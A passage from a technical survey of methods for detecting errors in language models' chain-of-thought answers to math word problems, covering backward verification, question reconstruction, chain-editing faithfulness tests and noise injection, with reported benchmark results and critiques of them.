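| Check | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution in one call | 55.0 |
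| Judge each step in one call | 57.2 |
| Collect the information, then judge the step | 63.1 |
| The same, with a worked example in the prompt | 64.2 |
| SelfCheck | 66.7 |

Rebuilding the step adds only 2.5 to 3.6 points over judging it directly from the same information. Collecting the relevant information first adds more, although 100 questions are too few to be confident about differences of this size. Raising the threshold on w increased the share of accepted solutions that were right from 59.4% to 82.2% on the full MathQA test set and from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K. It also caused more right solutions to be rejected on both datasets.

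Step checks are poor at catching omissions. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem in which Mary has two potted plants on each of 40 window ledges, received 18 more yesterday, and will give away one from each ledge. ChatGPT left out the 18 new plants and calculated 80 − 40 = 40 instead of 58. SelfCheck would probably pass this solution, because it collects only the information each step used, and no step used the 18.

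### A hidden number

A detector can test whether an answer reflects a number in the problem by hiding that number and trying to recover it from the answer. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for arithmetic problems. The model samples several candidate answers, then rewrites the question and each candidate as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam". A program replaces each number in the problem with X in turn, and the model solves for X ten times. The method selects the candidate that most often leads back to the original numbers.

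Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, dropped the rewriting, which can introduce mistakes. They replaced a number in the question with x, left the rest unchanged, and added a sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for x.

In one of their examples, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69 and the question asks for the smallest. Out of 40 traces, 24 answer 23, which is the middle number, and 16 give the right answer, 21. The detector hides the 69. If the smallest number is 21, the sum is 21 + 23 + 25 = 69, and the model recovers the hidden number in all ten attempts. If the smallest number is 23, the sum is 23 + 25 + 27 = 75, and the model fails to recover the 69 in all ten attempts.

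With N numbers in the question and M attempts at each, let Z be the number of successful recoveries for a candidate. The recovery rate is Z / (N · M), and a detector could flag answers for which it is low. Jiang and colleagues instead divide Z by the total for all candidates, which gives each candidate a backward share, P_B. They combine this with its forward share of the ordinary votes, P_F:

score = √(P_F · P_B)

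The answer 21 scores √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63 and the answer 23 scores almost 0, so the right answer wins despite losing the vote. But this formula can't detect an error that all traces share. When there is only one candidate answer, its backward share is 1 by definition, even if it recovers hardly anything, so a detector for single answers would have to use the recovery rate instead of the share.

The early results show a modest benefit. Weng and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3. Self-verification raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%, but the method could choose among five answers per question, while the baseline had only one. When they used self-verification to rerank the top two answers from self-consistency, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. The older code-davinci-001 gained less than 0.1 points over its single-answer baseline of 13.8%.

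Jiang and colleagues tested three models on six sets of word problems. With their stronger prompt, using the combined score instead of majority voting raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% for text-davinci-003, from 86.0% to 87.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 91.6% to 91.9% for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, voting failed on 505 questions and the combined score on 451. In 211 of these, none of the sampled answers was right, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded.

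They also measured the signal directly. Models recovered a hidden number about twice as often from a right candidate as from a wrong one.

Some numbers can't be recovered even from the right answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the question asks for her weekend earnings. The right answer is 13 hours × $13 = $169. Friday's hours don't affect the answer, so no calculation can recover the 9 from it. Rounding can also make a number unrecoverable. If 27 pupils travel in vans that hold 8 each, they need four vans, but so would any group of 25 to 32.

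Jiang and colleagues expect irrelevant numbers to do little harm, since they are equally hard to recover for every candidate. That reasoning holds when choosing among candidates, but a fixed threshold on the recovery rate would penalise right answers to questions with many irrelevant numbers.

A misreading causes a more serious problem. Suppose the model counts Friday as part of the weekend and answers 22 × $13 = $286. The table shows the value algebra gives for each hidden number, depending on how the model reads the question when it works backwards.

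| Hidden number | From $169, Friday left out | From $286, Friday left out | From $169, Friday counted | From $286, Friday counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (Friday) | undetermined | undetermined | 0 | 9 |
| 10 (Saturday) | 10 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 (Sunday) | 3 | 12 | −6 | 3 |
| 13 (dollars an hour) | 13 | 22 | 7.68 | 13 |

If the model reads the question correctly when working backward, it recovers three of the four numbers from the right answer and none from the wrong one. If it repeats the misreading, it recovers all four from the wrong answer and none from the right one. The detector would then score the wrong answer higher, and by a wider margin than the right answer gets when the model reads the question correctly.

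### A hidden question

RCoT, a method from Xue and colleagues, shows the model only the solution and has it write the problem that the solution seems to answer. The model then breaks the original and reconstructed problems into lists of conditions and checks whether each condition in one list follows from the other list. If an original condition doesn't follow from the reconstruction, the solution overlooked or changed it, and if a reconstructed condition doesn't follow from the original, the solution invented it. Finally, the model checks whether the two problems have the same question. Xue and colleagues tested RCoT on ChatGPT and on LLaMA-13B-Chat, a small open model from Meta.

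In one problem, Lana puts 72 nickels into stacks of 8. ChatGPT divided 72 by 5 and answered 14 stacks. In the reconstructed problem, Lana made piles of 5, so comparing it with the original showed both a missing condition (stacks of 8) and an invented one (piles of 5).

Reconstructing the problem does not reveal a plain arithmetic error. Suppose ChatGPT had written 72 ÷ 8 = 8. The solution would still mention 72 nickels and stacks of 8, so the reconstructed problem would match the original and the wrong answer would pass. Hiding a number could catch this error, because 8 stacks of 8 make 64 nickels instead of 72. SelfCheck could also catch it by redoing the division.

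Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by cause and counted how often RCoT identified that cause:

| Cause of the error | Wrong answers | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as slips in arithmetic or logic | 55 | 0 |

RCoT explained 26 of the 100 errors, or 58% of the 45 that comparing problems could be expected to find. These counts cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how many right answers RCoT would flag.

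Indirect evidence suggests that a careless comparison causes many false alarms. In the full method, ChatGPT revises any solution that RCoT flags, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 79.0% to 82.0%. When the model compared the two problems as whole texts instead of condition by condition, accuracy was 74.2%, lower than with no check at all, so the revisions must have spoiled more right answers than they fixed.

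Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, applied the idea to newer models. Their method, Trace Inversion, decides when a model should abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. The model writes a chain of thought, and a second prompt has it reconstruct the question from the chain alone. Three checks then vote on whether the two questions match:

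- A small embedding model turns each question into a vector and measures the cosine similarity between them.
- The language model itself judges whether both have the same framing, intent and context.
- Granite Guardian, a separate model from IBM for detecting unsupported text, judges whether the original question supports the reconstructed one.

If the majority finds a mismatch, the model abstains. Gourabathina and colleagues tested this with four models on nine question-answering datasets, which also cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and social bias. They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained when it would have been wrong. Trace Inversion was best in 33 of the 36 pairings of model and dataset, and beat the strongest competing method by 8.7 points on average.

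One of the datasets, GSM-MC, is a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The table shows abstain accuracy in per cent.

| | Trace Inversion | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.0 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 88.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.1 | 84.7 |

The best competing method on Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-120B also used perturbation. It adds a passage to the prompt that supports a different answer, and abstains if the model's answer usually changes.

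These figures are hard to interpret as error detection because abstain accuracy depends on how often the model is right. A model that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K with a standard chain-of-thought prompt, so its abstain accuracy would have been 93.4% if it had answered every question. That is higher than any figure in the table, and the five competing methods did not include a baseline that answers every question.

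The evidence is more convincing for questions that have no answer. The UMWP dataset contains word problems that its creators made unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary detail. A model that invents the missing detail will use it in its chain, so the invented detail should also appear in the reconstructed question. Trace Inversion's abstain accuracy on UMWP was 3.5 points below its average on the two answerable datasets in the same group, while the other methods' accuracy dropped by an average of 13.5 points.

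Embedding similarity was the best of the three checks for this group of mathematics and knowledge questions, with 84.2% against 80.7% for the majority vote. An invented number or condition apparently changes the vector enough to be detected. But embedding similarity missed a subtler change that Granite Guardian caught, when GPT-OSS-120B turned "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" into a question about who was more likely not to be comfortable.

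RCoT and Trace Inversion can both miss errors when the chain begins by restating the question. The model can copy that restatement, so the reconstructed question will match the original even if the later reasoning is wrong. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

### Checking the answer and the reasoning in turn

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also works backwards from the answer but does not hide a number. The model lists the conditions in the problem that a right answer must satisfy and tests the answer against them, for instance by substituting it into an equation. It can use software for algebra, counting and exact arithmetic, which reduces the risk of mistakes in the check.

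An answer can satisfy every condition tested and still be wrong. If the problem is to find the smallest positive integer divisible by both 4 and 6, 24 is divisible by both, but the right answer is 12. BiVerify therefore adds a forward check, in which the model lists the solution's key claims and tests whether each follows from the problem and the claims before it, and whether the solution is complete. BiVerify accepts an answer only if it passes in both directions. After a failure, the model revises either the solution or the plan for checking it and tries again, up to four checks in total.

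Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems, using seven settings of recent models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, some with extended reasoning ("thinking"). BiVerify raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%, compared with 54.4% for the backward check alone and 61.4% for the forward check alone. It corrected 261 of the 647 initially wrong answers and changed 22 of the 543 initially right answers to wrong ones.

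These numbers measure correction, but the records of the checks also give a rough idea of detection. In 421 cases the first answer passed both checks immediately, and about 81% of those answers were right. Every other case involved at least one failed check. Counting any failure as a flag gives approximately:

| | passes both checks | fails at least one (flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| right (543) | 341 | 202 |
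| wrong (647) | 80 | 567 |

On this reading, BiVerify flags 88% of wrong answers but also 37% of right ones. Some checks failed because they were poorly planned, so the false alarms partly reflect mistakes that BiVerify later corrected. The table pools all models and problems, so part of the gap between these rates may only reflect how hard the problems were.

Much of the accuracy gain may come from the additional reasoning that the checks require. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 44.1% to 71.2% with thinking off, but stayed at 88.8% with thinking on. With thinking off, the checks and revisions took about 28 calls and 534,000 tokens per problem. The only voting method in the comparison sampled three traces, so the results don't show whether BiVerify beats majority voting given the same compute.

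### When the model repeats its own misreading

In most of these experiments, the model that wrote the solution also did the rebuilding, so it could repeat its original misunderstanding. How much this hurts detection depends on what the detector hides. If it hides a number, repeating the misreading makes the wrong answer seem to fit the problem, as with Dana's Friday hours.

When a step is hidden and regenerated, the description of its target can carry over the original misunderstanding. In another of Xue and colleagues' examples, Rose picks four types of flower and drops one flower of each, but ChatGPT removes one petal from every flower. If SelfCheck described the target of that step as "subtract one petal from each flower", the regenerated step would contain the same mistake and support the original. Miao and colleagues request a short description of the target partly to limit this.

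When the question is hidden, the detector can catch a misreading only if it reappears in the reconstructed question. The risk is that the comparison with the original question then misses it. In an example from Xue and colleagues, Rebecca has eggs, bananas and marbles and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3, but the reconstructed problem groups all the items. ChatGPT found no difference when it compared the two texts as wholes, and detected the change only when it compared individual conditions. Trace Inversion is less exposed to this risk because two of its three votes come from other models.

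Miao and colleagues tested whether a different checker helps. They sampled two solutions to each of 500 questions per benchmark and used SelfCheck to choose between them. The choice affects accuracy only when exactly one solution is right. The accuracies they report imply how often SelfCheck picked the right solution in those cases, which is the within-problem AUROC for these pairs. The table gives it as a percentage, so chance is 50.

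| Solutions by | Checked by | GSM8K | MathQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 61 | 70 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 48 | 74 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 76 | 55 |

GPT-4 did no better than chance at choosing between its own GSM8K solutions, while the weaker GPT-3.5 picked the right one 62% of the time. Miao and colleagues suggest that two different models are less likely to make the same errors. But GPT-4 gave one right and one wrong solution for only 41 GSM8K questions, and the two checkers differed by about six questions there and by one or two on MathQA. On MATH, where the problems are harder, GPT-4 was the better checker by about 12 questions, so a different model seems to help only if it can also do the mathematics.

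## Editing the written steps and watching the answer

A detector can also edit part of the model's own chain, for example by inserting a mistake or by deleting, reordering or rephrasing steps. The model then finishes the edited chain and answers again. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests of this kind to measure faithfulness rather than to find wrong answers. Faithfulness is how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning. If a model settles on an answer first and then writes a chain that merely justifies it, damaging the chain should leave the answer unchanged.

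Lanham and colleagues ran four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Early answering: cut the chain off after each sentence and have the model answer from the part that remains.
- Adding mistakes: replace one sentence with a wrong version, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning of the chain and let the model continue.
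- Filler: replace the whole chain with dots.

The filler did not raise accuracy, so chains of thought don't help merely by giving the model more computation. Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the content of the steps matters more than their exact wording.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original chain, the model calculated 24% of 30% and got 7.2%. After an edit changed the 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

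The table shows the approximate share of answers that changed after a mistake in the chain, averaged over the mistake's position, and the model's accuracy with unedited chains.

| Task | Share of answers that changed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.52 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.23 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.21 | 71 |
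| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.20 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.11 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.07 | 96 |

Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model depends more on its chain of thought when it can't do the task without one. But more than half of the original answers on AQuA and LogiQA were wrong, and wrong answers may change more easily. Separate figures for right and wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only the total.

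### What an unchanged answer can mean

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted arithmetic errors into solutions to GSM8K problems. In one of them, Mark has 14 buttons, Shane gives him three times that many, and Sam then takes half of the total. The correct solution is 14 × 3 = 42, then 42 + 14 = 56, and half of 56 is 28. The edit changes the 56 to 54 and stops there, and the model has to continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish three possible responses to such an edit, which would look like this for Mark's buttons:

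- Propagation: the model halves 54 and answers 27. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did this.
- Correction: the model points out that 42 + 14 is 56, halves that and answers 28.
- Bypass: the model ignores the 54 without comment, halves 56 and answers 28.

A model can return its original answer either by correcting the edited step or by bypassing it, so a stable answer doesn't show which happened. To correct the step, the model must have processed it and detected the error, but a model that bypasses it may not depend on the written chain at all.

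None of these responses shows whether the original answer was right. Here, propagating the inserted error changed a right answer, so a detector that flags changed answers would raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that the model had originally forgotten Mark's own 14 buttons and halved 42 to get 21. If it corrected an error inserted in the multiplication, it would answer 21 again, and the detector would miss the wrong answer.

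Harmless edits are easier to interpret. If the step is reworded to "adding the 42 new buttons to his original 14 gives 56", sound reasoning should still lead to 28, and a different answer would suggest that the reasoning was fragile. An unchanged answer is a good sign but doesn't prove that the answer is right, because a chain that leaves out the 14 buttons could easily lead to 21 again after rephrasing.

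### How often right answers survive

Recent studies of edited chains mostly start from correct solutions, so they measure how often right answers return after an edit (the counterpart of r_C) but not how often wrong answers do (r_W).

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models, from Ministral 3B to large commercial models such as GPT 5.2, on 100 GSM8K problems per type of edit. Each model received the first steps of a correct solution, once unedited and once edited, and had to finish it. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent.

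| Edit | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 96.4 | 78.4 |
| Changed units, with the value still correct | 94.8 | 86.2 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4 | 93.5 |
| Missing steps, then a demand for the answer | 95.2 | 93.0 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8 | 97.4 |

Model size made the most difference when the reasoning contained a wrong equation. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT 5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it. Aravindan and Kejriwal mark only two of the drops for wrong equations as statistically significant. Those marks can't come from an ordinary comparison of accuracies, because Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 96 correct answers to 61 isn't marked.

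Even an edit that keeps the mathematics correct can change the answer. When a question asks only how long something takes, a model that continues in seconds may give the right duration in a different unit from the answer key. A detector would have to convert units before comparing answers. A stray claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4 led Ministral 8B to reinterpret the whole question. It answered 60 instead of 45, even though it did not use the false equation.

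Reasoning models recover much more reliably when they continue their own chains. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each chain and sampled eight continuations of each edited chain. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase. In most settings, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least robust.

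The wrong steps may have been milder than intended. Another language model wrote them, and the paper's example of one is correct. In the example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a new number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step sets the new number equal to both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, as the problem requires.

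Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it was meant to preserve the content. von Recum and colleagues link this to a drop in expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unedited chains expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and 8% in what the models wrote after it. Most other edits led the models to express more doubt than usual. On a separate set of logic problems, adding "Wait" after the edit improved recovery, by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated train of thought near the beginning.

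Doubt may not fully explain why the paraphrase had a larger effect than the other edits. It rewrote the entire chain up to the chosen point, whereas the others changed only the last step, so the difference could partly reflect how much text was replaced. Either way, anyone using a detector that paraphrases long chains can't assume that the edit is harmless.

Recovering from a wrong step also takes extra tokens. Eight of the nine models wrote chains 9–32% longer than the originals, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote chains nearly five times as long.

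### Difficulty and dependence on the chain

Jia and Mu asked when a model follows an inserted error. They took problems that a model had answered correctly and changed one step in the chain, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They then deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. On GSM8K they changed numbers or operators. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they used false statements, such as one that ruled out the correct option. The table shows the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's original accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

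| | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors in the reasoning more often on benchmarks that were harder for them. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, followed errors less often overall, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty.

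To check whether the difference came from difficulty rather than the type of edit, Jia and Mu swapped the edits between the benchmarks when testing Gemma. False statements on GSM8K still led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. In their regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. But the type of edit can still matter a lot within one task. On multistep arithmetic, false statements produced wrong answers 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than changed numbers.

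The benchmark averages may exaggerate the trend. Two human annotators reviewed a sample and concluded that many of the errors counted on BIG-Bench Hard were right answers that the scoring had missed. In a random part of the sample, they put the rate of propagation at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. These rates put the benchmarks in the same order as the averages do, but with a smaller gap. The multistep arithmetic result is less likely to be affected by this problem because integer answers are easier to score.

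The split between correction and bypass is much less certain. A language model sorted the continuations, and the bypass rate for Gemma on GSM8K was 94.5% with the original instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, bypass made up anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of all continuations that kept the right answer. The annotators mostly agreed with each other and classified many of the supposed corrections as bypass.

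Llama 3.1 8B had quite different results on GSM8K in this study and in *Fragile Thoughts*. It followed 12.4% of errors in its own chains, but its accuracy fell by 35 points when the errors were in reference solutions. The type of edit may explain some of the difference. Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the result of an equation, which the next step usually needs, while Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator, which could leave the correct result in the text. Jia and Mu also included only problems that the model had solved unaided.

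These results are a problem for error detection on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, most right answers stay the same after an error is inserted, perhaps because the model never needed the chain, and a wrong answer might stay the same for that reason too. On hard arithmetic, a detector that flagged every changed answer would have flagged 64.5% of Gemma's right answers.

### FACT-E

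A detector can avoid the ambiguity between correction and bypass by not using the new answer at all. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, have a model compare its original steps with a deliberately damaged version. They split a chain of L steps after step i, keep the beginning, and have the model write an alternative ending that contains one of five types of error:

- Operation error: a changed mathematical operation or procedure.
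- Conceptual swap: one concept in place of another.
- Misgeneralization: an invalid general rule drawn from a specific case.
- Reordered logic: steps in a different order.
- Contradiction: a conflict with a premise or an earlier result.

In one example, triangle DEF has a right angle at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7, and the problem asks for DE. In the original ending, the hypotenuse is correctly DF, so DF = 10 and DE = √(100 − 49) = √51. In the damaged ending, the hypotenuse is wrongly DE, which gives DE = 10. The model then chooses which ending follows more logically from the shared beginning, or rejects both.

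The comparison is meant to remove a bias. Models tend to approve of their own writing, so a high rating may reflect familiarity instead of a real connection between the steps. Suppose the true quality of the original ending is q₀, that of the damaged ending is q₁, and familiarity adds b to both ratings. The difference is then:

(q₀ + b) − (q₁ + b) = q₀ − q₁

The bias cancels out if it is equal for both endings, which is plausible because the same model wrote them from the same beginning. Sun and colleagues describe the edit as an instrumental variable, a statistical term for an outside source of variation that is unrelated to a hidden bias. They want to estimate how much the rating falls on average when they introduce an error.

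In practice, they replace the difference in ratings with a simple choice. The faithfulness score F is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the original:

F = [1 / (|E|(L − 1))] Σᵢ Σₑ 1[original ending preferred to ending with error e]

E is the set of error types, |E| is the number of types, and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. F differs slightly from the quantity in the theory. If the model detected no difference and picked at random, the average fall in the rating would be 0, but F would be 0.5.

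A high F also doesn't mean the original is correct. If the original solution forgot Mark's 14 buttons and the damaged version also added an arithmetic error, the original would still be better.

FACT-E therefore adds a second score, chain-to-answer consistency. The model judges N times whether the chain leads to the correct answer. C is the average probability of a positive judgement, with 0 for each negative one:

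C = (1/N) Σₙ P(Jₙ = 1) · 1[Jₙ = 1]

Here Jₙ is 1 if judgement n is positive and 0 otherwise. The final score is R = F × C, so R is high only when both F and C are high. For a five-step chain with one type of error at each of its four split points, F = 0.75 if the model prefers the original three times. If two of three judgements are positive, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, C = 1.7/3 = 0.57 and R = 0.43.

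Sun and colleagues used R to choose among several sampled solutions. The standard version tests every split point, while the lightweight version tests only three. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the chosen answers, an ordinary chain of thought, and majority voting over three traces.

| | One chain | Majority of three | FACT-E, lightweight | FACT-E, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
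| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.8 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-14B | 93.2 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| MATH-500, GPT-3.5 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 |

FACT-E usually beat majority voting, but only slightly on GSM8K, where one percentage point is five of the 500 questions. The standard version, which tests every split point, was not reliably better than the lightweight version, and it scored 4.4 points lower for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. The voting baseline was probably weak. Sun and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from sampling, so the three traces may have been almost identical. FACT-E also made more model calls than voting. The lightweight version made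 seven and the standard version made 25 on an eight-step chain, even with only one type of error per split point.

A more serious doubt is whether the consistency check had access to the right answer. Its published prompt contains the question, the chain and an answer field labelled "ground_truth". Sun and colleagues do not make clear whether they filled that field from the answer key or with the candidate's own answer. If they used the answer key, FACT-E was not a detector in the sense used here. They also report no AUROC and no rate of wrong answers caught, so their results are direct evidence about choosing between solutions but only indirect evidence about flagging errors.

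### The answer line at the end of the chain

In FACT-E, the damaged ending must include a final answer if the original does, so the model could choose between the two answers without examining the steps. Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that a stated answer can outweigh the steps when a model reads a finished chain.

Reference solutions to GSM8K often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave complete solutions to Qwen2.5-3B and had it state the answer. Corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. Most of that drop seems to come from corrupting the answer line. When Garcia removed that line and left the other steps intact, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Corrupting the middle third then had the largest effect, a drop of about 6 points.

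Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B in per cent, with 300 examples in each cell.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| Corrupted steps | 95 | 2 |

A correct answer line almost made up for corrupted steps, and a wrong one spoiled most of the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

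Qwen2.5-3B often copied the answer line when one was available, but it needed the steps to find the answer itself. Garcia interrupted the model as it solved problems and had it answer at once. It was right 2% of the time after one step, compared with 56% after a full solution.

The objection weakens conclusions from experiments that edit a finished chain and leave the stated answer in it. If the model only copies the answer from the last line, its answer won't change when an earlier step is edited, and it may seem to have bypassed the written steps. The final reasoning may also seem crucial because editing the last line changes the number the model copies.

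Experiments that delete everything after the edit are less vulnerable to this problem. Lanham and colleagues had the model write a new ending after each mistake, as did Jia and Mu, and von Recum and colleagues. Garcia presents one test as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' experiment, but it corrupts finished chains in place. Lanham and colleagues also recognised the problem with paraphrasing, and reworded only the beginning of a chain because the last steps usually state the answer. Their early-answering test is more vulnerable, since cutting the last sentence often removes the stated answer along with any reasoning in it.

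Deleting the end of the reasoning doesn't hide the answer if it also appears earlier. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's example of irrelevant extra steps, the problem asks for Rachel's age, and the padded solution states that she is 19 and that 19 is her favourite number before the model continues. High accuracy after such an edit is weak evidence that the model followed the reasoning.

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption experiments:

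1. Have the model answer from the question alone, and check that the chain improves accuracy significantly.
2. Record where the chain states its answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

If chains always state the answer in the same place, the experimenter should also repeat the test with that statement removed. A detector would likewise have to remove stated answers from the chain before each rerun. In Garcia's tests, small models followed the stated answer most often. When a wrong answer line came after correct steps, Mistral-7B followed it in 98% of cases, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%.

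## Adding noise to activations, embeddings and weights

Editing a written chain of thought requires choosing which step to change and how, and even a paraphrase that looks harmless can lower accuracy. A detector can avoid these choices by leaving the text unchanged and adding a little noise to the model's activations, embeddings or weights.

A language model works with three sets of numbers:

- Weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. They stay the same for every question.
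- A token embedding is the list of numbers that represents one token when it enters the network.
- Activations are the numbers that the network computes from the embeddings and weights for a particular text. It computes them layer by layer (Llama-2-7B has 32 layers), and the last ones determine the probability of each possible next token.

Suppose a model is about to write an exponent and gives "6" a probability of 52% and "4" a probability of 47%. A tiny random change to the model's activations, embeddings or weights could put "4" ahead. If "6" had a probability of 99.9%, the same change would leave it ahead. Adding noise therefore tests how easily the model's choice of each token changes, and nobody has to decide in advance where to look for a mistake or what kind to look for.

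Token probabilities already reveal a near-tie like this one, so adding noise is worth the extra computation only if it provides information they don't. It might, because a token can have a low probability for harmless reasons, such as a choice between two synonyms. Adding noise tests how much that probability depends on small changes in the model's computation. Both methods can miss an error if the model is highly confident in the wrong answer.

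Researchers have also used noise at the end of a trace to train a separate detector, but the following three methods need no training.

### Noise in the activations while the model writes

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, add noise while the model is answering. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a list ε of random numbers, each between 0 and a maximum α.
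2. Have the model answer the question. At every token, add ε to the activations h in roughly the top third of the layers, so that h′ = h + ε.
3. Repeat with a new ε until there are K answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of the answers, and flag the most common one if the entropy is high.

Liu and colleagues add noise to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately. They use the same ε throughout an answer, so each answer effectively comes from a slightly different model. These variants are a rough stand-in for the other models that the same training data could have produced. Unlike ordinary sampling, which varies only the token drawn from the model's probabilities, noise changes the probabilities themselves.

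The score is answer entropy, which is calculated the same way as semantic entropy for numerical answers. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. If two traces answer 3 and one answers 4, the entropy is 0.64.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B-chat, taking ten answers per question with α = 0.07. They counted a question as an error if the most common answer was wrong. Noise raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761, while accuracy hardly changed, going from 23.6% to 24.1%. But Meta released the model in 2023, and newer models of similar size solve most of these grade-school problems.

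Five other small models also improved on GSM8K, by 2 to 7 points. The largest of the six had 13 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

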